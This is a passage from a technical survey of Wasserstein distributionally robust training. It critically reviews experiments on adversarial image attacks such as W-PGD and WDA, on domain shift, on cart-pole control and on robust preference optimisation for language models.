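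A strong penalty on the weights lowered the bound to about 800 but raised the clean error rate to nearly 12%. WRM with γ = 1,000 did no better than ERM with the same penalty. Their error rates under the attack were 43.6% and 43.3%, compared with 36.4% for γ = 1. The team found no setting that combined a proven guarantee with good clean accuracy and a clear gain in robustness.

The bound is probably very loose. In the main experiment, the curvature was below about 0.74 at the 98% of training images that passed the Hessian test. The proven bound is millions of times higher, and the true requirement presumably lies between the two. The theory therefore supports WRM's practical results on MNIST through a check after training, not a proof.

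### Reception, criticism and an independent test

ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2018, and Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that its reviewers gave it a total of 27 out of 30. In the abstract, Sinha and colleagues claim only that WRM matches or outperforms heuristic methods for imperceptible perturbations. The experiments at small budgets fit that claim, but they are weaker evidence that WRM is the better training method in general.

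The MNIST experiment used a small network and small, almost black-and-white images of digits. The team later fine-tuned a much larger network, ResNet-50, on 2,000 photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. With perturbations of the raw pixels and γ = 1, they described WRM as competitive with the other methods, a more modest result than on MNIST.

The experiments also set ε for every other method to the radius WRM achieved, so they do not show whether those methods would have done better with another ε. WRM trains against a stronger adversary at equal radii, so PGD training with a somewhat larger ε might have matched its performance. A fairer design would train each method at several radii and compare error under attack among networks with equal clean accuracy.

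The attacks were also weak by later standards. Running them for more than 15 steps, or from several random starting points, could raise the error rates by different amounts for different networks. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, appeared only in 2020. Sinha and colleagues do not report how much the MNIST results varied between repeated training runs. This matters where error rates are near 1%, because a difference of half a percentage point is only 50 of the 10,000 test images.

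In the independent MNIST test by Staib and Jegelka, multi-step pointwise training instead outperformed WRM. Both studies used multi-step pointwise attacks, so the type of attack alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Differences in the training budgets, the distance between images, or the amount of tuning each method received could explain it.

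## Experiments on CIFAR-10 under per-example and distributional attacks

Methods that train against a distributional adversary should do best against distributional attacks, yet most researchers had tested them only with pointwise attacks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and proposed what they believed was the first distributional attack. Sinha and colleagues had already run WRM's penalised search on MNIST test images, which amounts to a distributional attack, but they used it to measure distances and losses, not accuracy.

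A pointwise attack searches only the W∞ ball. If a network trades some pointwise robustness for protection against uneven perturbations, a pointwise test measures the lost robustness but not the added protection.

Bui and colleagues report that their soft-ball versions of PGD training, TRADES and MART are more robust than the standard versions "in various settings". But the gain under pointwise attacks may come from training perturbations that exceeded ε = 8/255 by up to a tenth, rather than from the shared budget. PGD training with ε = 8.8/255 would be the natural control.

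### An attack with a shared budget

The attack of Bai, Jiang and colleagues, W-PGD, repeats the first-order step for a small Wasserstein ball on the test images. After each step, a projection keeps the whole test set within budget. If D is the root mean square distance of the perturbed images x̂ᵢ from their originals xᵢ, and D exceeds δ, the projection shrinks every perturbation by the same factor:

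x̂ᵢ ← xᵢ + (δ/D)(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)

Suppose two images have moved by 0.1 and 1, so that D is 0.711, and the budget is δ = 0.5. The projection multiplies both distances by about 0.70, giving 0.07 and 0.70. PGD would instead cut the second distance to 0.5 and leave the first at 0.1.

Strictly, D should be the Wasserstein distance between the original and perturbed test sets, which requires an optimal transport solver to compute. Bai, Jiang and colleagues found that this required too much computation, so they matched each image with its own perturbed version. This can only overestimate the distance, so the attack never exceeds its budget, though it may use slightly less than the full amount.

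The choice of loss matters more for W-PGD than for PGD, because W-PGD's perturbation budget is shared across images and should not go to those already misclassified. W-PGD therefore uses ReDLR, the loss introduced earlier, which is zero on such images. For a correctly classified image with class scores of 5, 3 and 1, ReDLR is −0.5, and an attack that changes the scores to 4.2, 3.8 and 1 raises it to about −0.13. ReDLR is a ratio of score gaps, so doubling all the scores leaves it unchanged. Unlike cross-entropy, it therefore does not go flat just because a network is very confident.

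### RobustBench networks under W-PGD

RobustBench is a public leaderboard and repository of networks that resist pointwise attacks. It ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines two PGD variants, a search for the nearest decision boundary and a random search that uses no gradients. The standard CIFAR-10 budgets are a maximum pixel change of 8/255 or a Euclidean distance of 1/2. Bai, Jiang and colleagues ran W-PGD for 50 steps on the repository's networks, with a W2 ball of the same radius. The table gives the average remaining accuracy in per cent.

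| Attack | Largest pixel change, δ = 8/255 | Euclidean distance, δ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (pointwise) | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| W-PGD with cross-entropy | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| W-PGD with DLR | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| W-PGD with ReDLR | 45.46 | 61.69 |

DLR, the original AutoAttack loss, keeps rising after an image is misclassified. A W2 adversary can copy any pointwise attack of the same radius, so the worst-case accuracy under a W2 attack is at most the AutoAttack accuracy. W-PGD with DLR was therefore much weaker than the worst-case attack, as was W-PGD with cross-entropy when the budget limited the largest pixel change. Only W-PGD with ReDLR benefited much from the freedom to perturb some images more than others.

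The drop from 57.66% to 45.46% is unsurprising, since the W2 ball contains the W∞ ball. For example, an adversary that attacks only a tenth of the images can move each of them by √10 δ, or about 25/255 per pixel. The differences between networks are more informative. The table shows five networks at δ = 8/255, using RobustBench's labels, which give the first author and year of the paper that introduced each network.

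| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Pointwise attack (%) | W2 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom 2019 | 87.03 | 49.25 | 41.85 |
| Chen 2020 | 86.04 | 51.56 | 29.66 |
| Gowal 2020, extra images | 91.10 | 65.88 | 50.55 |
| Gowal 2021, 100 million synthetic images | 88.74 | 66.11 | 59.34 |
| Rebuffi 2021, extra images | 92.23 | 66.58 | 47.97 |

The last three differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point under the pointwise attack but by more than 11 under the W2 attack. Chen 2020 is two points more accurate than Engstrom 2019 under the pointwise attack but 12 points less accurate under the W2 attack. The gap between the two attacks also appears at small budgets. At δ = 2/255, Chen 2020's accuracy is 79.68% under the pointwise attack and 67.45% under the W2 attack.

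Pointwise accuracy is the share of images whose nearest misclassified point is more than δ away, and it does not depend on how much farther away that point is. For example, two networks could both classify every clean image correctly and have 40% of the images 4/255 from the decision boundary. The other 60% could be 9/255 away for the first network and 30/255 away for the second. Both would have a pointwise accuracy of 60% at δ = 8/255. A W2 adversary with the same δ could push every image across the first network's boundary, reducing its accuracy to zero. Against the second network, it could push only about a tenth of the distant images across, leaving accuracy at 53.6%.

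### Fine-tuning with distributional TRADES

Two years later, Bai, He and colleagues used W-PGD in training. Their distributional TRADES penalises the change in a network's predictions when an attack perturbs the whole dataset within a shared W2 budget. They took five RobustBench networks that already resisted pointwise attacks and fine-tuned them for up to 20 epochs. The budget was δ = 8/255, with distance between images measured by the largest pixel change, and the weight β on this penalty was 6.

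The experiments used 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for training and the other 10,000 to choose the best epoch. To reduce overfitting, each network's weights were changed before fine-tuning. Some runs reset the last layer to random values and trained only that layer. Others added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network.

To divide the shared budget among batches of 512 images, they needed a current value of G, the root mean square gradient length over the full training set. Each new estimate Ĝ, from a random tenth of that set, updated a running value:

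G ← G + η(Ĝ − G)

With η = 1, the running value is the latest estimate, while η = 0.1 averages over many batches. The best setting for every network had η = 1, but η = 1 did not always do better, contrary to their statement. When they trained all layers of one network with a learning rate of 0.1, its accuracy under the W2 attack was 47.91% with η = 0.1 and 45.20% with η = 1.

The estimate adds a moderate amount of computation. It takes 4,000 input gradients, one for each image in a tenth of the training set, while the 20-step attack on a batch takes 10,240. Bai, He and colleagues consider the procedure infeasible for much larger synthetic datasets. But the precision of a sample average depends mainly on the sample's size, not on the fraction of the dataset it covers, so 4,000 images out of 20 million might well be enough.

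They also compared this batch-by-batch attack with W-PGD on the full budget and describe it as slightly weaker. That is true of the two networks trained on synthetic images, one of which had an accuracy of 76.57% under the batch attack and 76.54% under the full one. The original TRADES network had an accuracy of 70.61% under a pointwise attack, 63.99% under the batch attack and 57.56% under the full one, so the batch attack produced only about half of the further drop in accuracy.

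The next table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, in per cent, for the best setting they found for each network.

| Network | Data beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean | Pointwise attack | W2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2019 (TRADES) | none | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee 2024 | none | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal 2020 | external images | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
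| Cui 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| Wang 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy under the W2 attack rose for all five networks, by 7.5 and 9.7 points for the two previously trained only on CIFAR-10 and by 1.2 to 4.9 points for the other three. Additional data, synthetic or not, seems to explain the smaller gains. The abstract attributes them to pre-training on 20 to 100 million synthetic images, but the synthetic datasets in the experiment had 20 million images, and Gowal 2020, which gained the least, used additional images that were not synthetic. Fine-tuning used only the original CIFAR-10 images, so these three networks may have lost some of what they had learned from the additional images.

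Bai, He and colleagues also claim in the abstract that fine-tuning maintains pointwise robustness. It improved for the first two networks but fell by between 1.4 and 3.1 points for the other three. They acknowledge this decrease later in the paper and suggest training from scratch on a combined objective, with one penalty for W2 attacks and another for pointwise ones, but leave the experiment to future work because of the computation it would take.

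The results depended on which layers were trained and on the learning rate. For the original TRADES network, training only the last layer lowered accuracy under the W2 attack to between 37.9% and 41.8%, and all of the improvement came from training the whole network. The opposite held for the Cui 2023 network, where training all layers with a learning rate of 0.1 reduced clean accuracy to 64% or less and accuracy under the W2 attack to about 19%.

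The experiment has no control that trains the same networks for another 20 epochs with ordinary TRADES. The first two networks also became more robust to pointwise attacks, which suggests that further training with a validation set may have helped them regardless of the type of adversary. That explanation fits Cui 2023 and Wang 2023 less well. Their accuracy rose under the W2 attack but fell under pointwise attacks, so fine-tuning seems to have traded pointwise robustness for distributional robustness.

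The tests also used the training attack, 20-step W-PGD with ReDLR, and a 20-step pointwise attack in place of AutoAttack. The pointwise attack was weaker than AutoAttack. Before fine-tuning, Gowal 2020 had a pointwise accuracy of 66.44% in this experiment, but 62.80% under AutoAttack in the earlier study by Bai, Jiang and colleagues.

### Does a lower worst-case loss mean fewer errors?

All these methods train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the number of errors, because the error count itself has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Bai, Jiang and colleagues also used the loss to estimate accuracy. If V(δ) is the worst expected loss at radius δ and W is the average clean loss on misclassified images, their approximate bound for small δ is

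accuracy under attack / clean accuracy ≥ (W − V(δ)) / (W − V(0))

Suppose the average loss is 0.3 overall and 2 on misclassified images, and an attack raises the overall average to 0.64. The network should then keep at least (2 − 0.64)/(2 − 0.3) = 80% of its clean accuracy. The bound assumes that a permitted attack hardly changes the distribution of images within either the correctly classified or the misclassified group. This is a strong assumption because a W2 adversary gains most by pushing selected images from one group into the other.

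The link between loss and accuracy is much weaker in general. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) compared ranking classifiers by their worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball with ranking them by their worst-case error rate. They proved that the two rankings agree for all datasets, radii and classifiers only if the loss takes one value for every correct prediction of a given label and a higher value for every wrong one, with the same difference for all labels. Cross-entropy fails this condition because it is lower for a confident correct prediction than for a hesitant one.

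Average loss and error rate can rank two networks in opposite orders. For example, in a two-class problem, network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every image, so it makes no errors and has an average loss of 0.51. Network B gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the images and 0.3 on the rest, so it has a 10% error rate but an average loss of only 0.13.

Their second theorem shows that, for cross-entropy, DLR and several other losses, a classifier whose worst-case error rate is arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one that makes no errors anywhere in the ball. For example, with ten classes, a network can classify every image correctly while giving the correct label a probability of 10.9% and each other label 9.9%, for a cross-entropy of 2.22. Another network can misclassify every image by giving the correct label 49% and one wrong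 label 51%, for a cross-entropy of 0.71. If both networks give these probabilities at every input, 2.22 and 0.71 are also their worst-case losses.

This is compatible with the earlier certificate, which bounds the error rate by the worst-case loss divided by ln 2. A low enough loss still guarantees few errors, but at higher losses, the network with the lower loss is not necessarily more accurate.

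The theorems allow any classifier, including ones that err at a single isolated point, so they don't establish how often accuracy and cross-entropy under attack rank trained networks differently. Le and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the CIFAR-10 test set. They point to one of the eight that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18, for W1, W2 and W∞ balls. They also found individual test images that one network misclassified, but with a lower loss than a second network that classified them correctly. They selected these images to illustrate the theorem, so the one disagreement on the full test set is more meaningful evidence.

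### Attacking the error rate directly

The same mismatch weakens W-PGD. Moving an image halfway to the decision boundary raises ReDLR but causes no error, so W-PGD wastes any budget it uses on images that never cross. As in the earlier example of four images, the optimal attack on the error rate pushes the images closest to the boundary just across it and leaves the rest in place, except for at most one split image.

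Le and colleagues built an attack on this principle, the Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA). Its first stage searches for a nearby misclassified version of each image. On CIFAR-10, it moves the image separately towards each of the three highest-scoring wrong labels, in steps of δ/4. If the prediction becomes wrong within 16 steps, the search halves the last step eight times to find a point just beyond the boundary. It keeps the closest such point. The second stage solves a linear program to determine how much of each image's probability mass to move within the total budget. Other attacks can supply the candidate points for this stage.

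The table compares the two attacks on six of their ten CIFAR-10 networks at δ = 8/255. The pointwise column uses the minimum-margin attack, the strongest of the five they ran on all the networks.

| Network | Clean (%) | Pointwise attack (%) | W2, W-PGD (%) | W2, WDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson 2024, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.82 | 58.72 | 42.57 |
| Wang 2023, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.84 | 55.57 | 38.32 |
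| Cui 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16 | 67.84 | 50.96 | 35.17 |
| Wang 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44 | 67.46 | 52.34 | 34.73 |
| Xu 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69 | 65.84 | 52.38 | 40.76 |
| Sehwag 2022, ResNet-18 | 84.59 | 56.01 | 46.71 | 25.19 |

WDA reduced accuracy by a further 12 to 25 points on the nine robust networks. The tenth, an ordinary network, was at 0% under both attacks. Even for the most robust network, an adversary with a shared budget can cause errors on more than half of the test set. Xu 2023 again shows that the two kinds of robustness differ, since its pointwise accuracy is five points below that of the larger Wang 2023 network but it does better under WDA.

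For the ResNet-18, the largest part of the improvement over W-PGD came from better use of the budget and from stopping close to the boundary. W-PGD alone reduced accuracy to 46.71%. Le and colleagues then used W-PGD only to supply candidate points, including some from a run with four times the budget. They pulled these points back towards the boundary and let the linear program choose among them, which reduced accuracy to 31.42%. Replacing W-PGD's candidates with those from their own search lowered it to 25.19%.

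The last part is less certain because the published search has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Unless the code adds one, some of the perturbed images may not be valid. That would not affect the comparison between the first two figures. Under a pointwise limit, the search was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving the ResNet-18 at 58.54% accuracy compared with 55.54%, but it took 4 minutes rather than 104.

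These results make the fine-tuning gains harder to interpret. Before fine-tuning, the Cui 2023 and Wang 2023 networks were 53% and 52% accurate under the W-PGD attack of Bai, He and colleagues, but only about 35% accurate under WDA. Fine-tuning raised each network's accuracy under W-PGD with ReDLR by less than five points. It may have moved the decision boundary away from the images, or it may only have made ReDLR less useful for finding the boundary. Running WDA on the fine-tuned networks would distinguish between these explanations.

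### Wasserstein training and the leading networks

Le and colleagues compared ten networks, none of which was trained on a W2 ball. Bartoldson 2024 had the highest pointwise accuracy, at 73.8%. The strongest networks come from papers on larger networks, training images from better diffusion models, and a modified KL loss.

The best Wasserstein result from the earlier experiments was 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, achieved with the convex-network adversary of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. At that distance, Bai, Jiang and colleagues list 69.2% for Engstrom 2019 and 85.0% for the larger Wang 2023 network. The training method can't explain most of this difference, because PGD training reached only 50.3% in the setup of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. Network size, data and training time probably matter more. The adversary's advantage over PGD training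 has yet to be tested in a large network trained on millions of synthetic images.

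## Experiments on shifted data and changed environments

Data can also shift without an attacker, as when a car drives into another city, a phone camera replaces a scanner, or a machine's parts wear out. A low worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball guarantees a low loss on any such shift inside the ball. Training for the worst case can do worse than ERM on a particular shift, because it gives up some performance on other distributions to protect against the worst one.

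### Digits from unseen domains

In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from only one source and tested them on images from others.

Pixel distance suits this task badly. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by a third of the full range, as a new background might, moves the image by about 9.3. Erasing the digit moves it by 9.2 on average. A limit large enough to allow new backgrounds would therefore also let the adversary erase the digits.

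Volpi and colleagues instead measure the transport cost in the network's feature space. If g(x) is the vector that the last hidden layer computes from the image x, the cost of moving x0 to x is

c(x, x0) = ½ ‖g(x) − g(x0)‖²

and changing the label has infinite cost, as before. A change of colour or texture then costs nothing as long as the features stay the same. Training proceeds in K rounds, each with three steps:

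1. Train the network on the current dataset for a while (100 updates in the digit experiments).
2. Draw as many images from the dataset as it originally contained, and run 15 steps of gradient ascent from each one on the loss minus γ times the cost.
3. Add the resulting images to the dataset with their original labels.

After the last round, the network trains on the enlarged dataset. This method keeps the originals and every perturbed image, whereas WRM discards each perturbed image after one update. A later round can start from an image that an earlier round already perturbed, so several rounds can move an image much further from the original than a single round can.

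The gradient formula of Volpi and colleagues leaves out a term for the layers that compute the features. The envelope theorem allows the perturbed image to be treated as fixed in WRM because the transport cost there does not depend on the parameters. In this method, the cost changes with the parameters because training changes g, which adds the missing term. Volpi and colleagues call the iterative procedure a heuristic, so the support for it comes from the experiments.

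They trained on 10,000 MNIST images and tested on four other digit datasets. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, MNIST-M contains MNIST digits on coloured photographic backgrounds, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and USPS contains handwritten digits from US mail. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the lowest and highest results over 44 combinations of γ and K.

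| Test set | ERM | One round, γ = 1 | Four rounds, γ = 1 | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 28.4 to 34.6 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 53.9 to 60.1 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 | 40.5 to 45.0 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.8 to 78.8 |

Four rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points on the first three sets. These gains are useful, but the network still misclassified two thirds of the SVHN images. On USPS, all 44 settings did worse than ERM, averaging 77.5% accuracy. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to how closely USPS resembles MNIST. Their procedure searches for difficult images far from the training data, so it adds few that look like USPS.

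Volpi and colleagues varied the penalty γ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴, and it made surprisingly little difference. After four rounds, accuracy on SVHN was 32.8% at the smallest value and 34.0% at the largest. They welcome this, because nobody can tune γ without data from the target domain. But it also casts doubt on what the transport cost contributes. At γ = 10⁻⁶ there is almost no penalty, and only the number of ascent steps limits the perturbation. At γ = 10⁴, a search that converged would leave the features almost unchanged, so the added images should have had little effect. Perhaps the searches did not converge, since a step size of 1 can badly overshoot when the penalty is that steep. The results support adding adversarial images to the training set, but they are weak evidence for limiting those images with a Wasserstein ball.

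Measuring the cost in feature space worked better on the unseen domains than measuring it in pixel space, with γ = 10⁴ and one round in both cases. But distances in the two spaces are not in comparable units, so the two adversaries may have had very different budgets. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of space.

On SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN, the method also did better than dropout, which switches off random units during training. Combining the method with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, improved results further. ADDA, a domain adaptation method, is a harder baseline because it trains on unlabelled images from the target domain. It was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN, and it failed to converge on SVHN. Given ADDA's advantage, coming close to it on MNIST-M is a good result.

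Volpi and colleagues also trained seven networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the network with the highest top class score. This raised accuracy further on several test sets, though again not on USPS. They compared it with an equally large ensemble of ERM networks, so its lead does not come simply from having more networks.

### Driving scenes in other places and weather

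In the second experiment, the network had to assign a class such as road or building to every pixel in computer-generated street scenes from the SYNTHIA dataset. Volpi and colleagues trained on 900 images from one place in one condition, such as a highway at night, and tested in two other places under five conditions each. They scored the results by mean intersection over union. For each class, this metric divides the number of pixels assigned to the class by both the prediction and the correct labelling by the number assigned to it by at least one of them, then averages the ratios over classes.

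With one round of augmentation, networks trained on highway images did better than ERM in all 50 comparisons. The improvement was largest for night images. Averaged over conditions, the score rose from 11.7% to 20.5% in a city resembling New York and from 14.5% to 23.0% in an old European town. Volpi and colleagues explain that ERM training on night scenes strongly biases a network towards dark images, and that worst-case training counteracts this bias.

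When trained on the city in spring, the augmented network instead did worse than ERM in nine of ten comparisons, and its average score on the highway fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. A spring training set already contains bright, varied scenes, so it may have less of the bias that the method corrects. But networks trained on the highway in spring improved in every test, so the season can't be the whole explanation. Without data from the target domain, a user couldn't tell whether the method would help or hurt.

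### Balancing a pole under changed physics

Sinha and colleagues tested a changed environment rather than changed images. Their agent had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. An episode ended when the pole fell too far, the cart moved too far from its starting point, or 400 steps had passed.

The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one. After an action leads to a new state s′, the update is

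Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r(s) + λ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward, α the step size and λ a discount on later rewards. The robust version replaces the simulator's next state ŝ with a nearby worse one:

s′ = the state s that minimises r(s) + λ max over a of Q(s, a) + γ c(s, ŝ)

This is WRM's penalised search with reward in place of loss, so the adversary minimises instead of maximising. The agent stored Q as a table, with 30 intervals for the pole's angle and 15 for its angular velocity. In this experiment, Sinha and colleagues dropped the middle term of the search. This made the perturbation independent of Q, so standard convergence results for tabular Q-learning still apply.

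Without that term, the adversary always tips the pole further over, because the reward, e^(−|angle|), is highest when the pole is upright. With squared distance as the cost, it tips the pole by e^(−|angle|)/(2γ), which is almost the same at every small angle.

After training, Sinha and colleagues halved or doubled the pole's mass and length, and weakened or strengthened gravity by a factor of five. The table gives the mean episode length over 1,000 trials.

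| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents reached 400 steps in the three easier environments (a light pole, a long pole and weak gravity). In the harder ones, the agents differed by far more than the standard errors, which were all below 5 steps. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the perturbations made it explore more.

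This is the method's clearest success on a shift without an attacker, but the comparison is narrow. Sinha and colleagues compared the robust agent only with an ordinary one, because the radius of the Wasserstein ball changes with the agent's behaviour and gives no obvious ε for rival methods. An agent trained with random tilts of the same size would have been a useful control. The agents also used a table of Q values, which is far simpler than a neural network, so the result is little evidence about deep reinforcement learning.

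The changes in physics also had effects similar to the adversary's perturbations. A short pole or strong gravity makes a tilted pole fall faster, and the adversary had been tipping the pole over throughout training. A different kind of shift, such as a motor delay or a constant leftward force, would be a harder test.

### Images with random noise

Kwon and colleagues tested their gradient-penalty version of Wasserstein training on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They compared the penalty with ERM and Mixup, which trains on blends of images. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on all 50,000 images, with noise in 1% of the test pixels.

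| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.1 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 51.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 93.1 | 87.4 | 73.5 | 62.1 |
| Mixup | 94.8 | 82.5 | 75.2 | 50.0 |
| Mixup with gradient penalty | 93.5 | 87.3 | 73.8 | 60.6 |

The gradient penalty lowers accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point, but raises it on noisy images by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on CIFAR-100. Mixup has the best accuracy on clean images and the worst on noisy ones. When 4% of pixels are noisy, accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by 39.7 points with ERM and 32.9 with the gradient penalty, so the penalty still helps but no longer prevents a large drop.

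The advantage on noisy images grew with the amount of training data. With 2,500 CIFAR-100 images, the penalty gained only 1.2 points over ERM. The penalty seems mainly to make the network less sensitive to its input, and Kwon and colleagues found smaller input gradients on test images throughout training. If it mainly prevented overfitting, one would expect it to help most when data are scarce.

Salt-and-pepper noise is very different from a worst-case perturbation. Changing 1% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image moves it a Euclidean distance of about 3, six times the standard attack radius of 0.5. ERM still classified 84% of these images correctly, because random noise seldom points along the gradient. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so a random step of length 3 typically changes the loss about as much as a step of length 3/√3072, or 0.05, along the gradient. The change in loss from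 either step is proportional to the length of the gradient, so penalizing that length helps against random noise as well as attacks.

That argument is only a linear approximation, and Kwon and colleagues tested a single kind of corruption. Blur and fog change neighbouring pixels together, so they are not random directions in this sense. The study also does not include training with noisy images, the obvious alternative for someone who expected noise.

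### Preference training for language models

Developers adjust a language model to people's preferences by showing it pairs of responses to a prompt, with a label for the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with an ordinary loss function. If people preferred response a to response b for the prompt s, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ( β [ log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) − log(π(b|s)/π₀(b|s)) ] )

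Here π is the probability the model gives a response, π₀ is the same probability before preference training, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. The constant β controls how far the model may move from where it was before preference training.

A model's users may have different preferences from the people who labelled the data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore minimise the worst DPO loss over a Wasserstein or KL ball around the preference data. The Wasserstein version adds the gradient penalty for small balls to the DPO loss, because searching for worst-case examples would be impractical at this scale. The KL version gives more weight to pairs with a high loss.

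The gradient penalty does not fit this problem well. Text is discrete, so the gradient has to be taken with respect to a continuous representation of it, such as its word embeddings. A change in preferences also reverses some labels without changing the text, and a gradient cannot represent a reversed label. The KL version can at least give more weight to pairs whose labels disagreed with the majority.

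In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text, and then evaluated it as the reward shifted towards anger. DPO did best when the reward was close to the training reward, but its performance fell sharply as the reward shifted. Both robust versions stayed stable over the whole range.

A second experiment used a Llama model with one billion parameters and a reward model that rates responses on 19 qualities, such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues derived the training preferences from two qualities at a time and evaluated the trained models on five measures, three of which were not used in training. Both robust versions scored higher than DPO on all five measures, for each of the three pairs of qualities used in training.

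The last experiment measured general ability on six public benchmarks after training on the reward model's overall score. IFEval tests instruction following, MUSR tests multi-step reasoning, MATH contains mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. BBH and MMLU cover many subjects. The table gives scores in per cent for one setting of each method.

| Model size | Training | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
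|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | DPO | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| 1 billion | Wasserstein | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
| 1 billion | KL | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| 3 billion | DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 billion | Wasserstein | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 billion | KL | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |

The Wasserstein version improved instruction following by 4 and 7 points and changed little else. The KL version gained 19 points on instruction following and 11 on mathematics with the larger model. Xu and colleagues report only DPO and the KL version at eight billion parameters, citing limits on computation. The Wasserstein penalty requires second derivatives, while the KL version uses only the losses.

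These scores are hard to interpret as measures of robustness to changing preferences, since the benchmarks mostly have fixed correct answers. The comparison also omits the models before preference training. If DPO had damaged their ability to follow instructions, any method that changed the models less would look better. In all three experiments, reward models supplied the preferences, so the results don't show how well the methods work when preferences differ between real groups of people.

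### Wireless transmission of meaning

Semantic communication systems send a compact description of a message's content instead of its exact bits. One neural network encodes an image or sentence, another prepares the code for transmission, and two more reverse these steps at the receiver. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the usual way to train these networks.

*Distributionally Robust Wireless Semantic Communication with Large AI Models* (Le, Wanasekara and colleagues, 2025) nests one Wasserstein problem inside another. The inner problem trains the system that encodes meaning against worst-case changes to the input, and the outer problem trains the transmission networks against worst-case disturbances on the wireless channel. Because the adversaries are separate, each source of error can have its own budget.

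They compared the system with existing semantic communication methods on images and text. They report that it matched the best of them in clean conditions and performed better when the input or the channel deteriorated. They used PSNR and SSIM, which compare the received image with the original, and BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words. These measures favor exact reproduction, so a faithful paraphrase could score badly even though the system is meant to preserve meaning.

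### Do real shifts resemble the worst case?

Many natural shifts fall outside the ball, so the guarantee does not cover them. The feature-space cost of Volpi and colleagues is meant to bring them closer, but the final layer uses only the features, so an image whose features hardly change gets almost the same prediction as before. ERM misclassified 45% of MNIST-M, so most of those digits must have moved far in feature space, and a small ball would exclude them. Adding images over several rounds lets training reach images farther from the original data, which may be why four rounds worked better than one.

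Natural shifts also have a structure that the adversary's perturbations lack. Fog affects every photograph in much the same way, whereas a W2 adversary perturbs each image in a separate direction. Training against it helps with fog only if the network becomes less sensitive in directions in which fog also changes images. In the pole-balancing experiment, which had the largest gains, the adversary's perturbations and the changes in physics went in the same direction. On USPS, by contrast, the adversary prepared the network for larger changes than the test data contained, and accuracy fell.

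The image, pole-balancing and language-model experiments also lack a comparison with a pointwise adversary of matched size on the same shift, so they do not isolate the effect of the shared budget. PGD training might have given similar gains on SVHN or noisy CIFAR-10 images.

These three groups of experiments used benchmark datasets, simulators and reward models rather than deployed systems, and the researchers chose the shifts themselves. The results are therefore evidence about which changes the method can handle, but not about how often such changes occur in practice.
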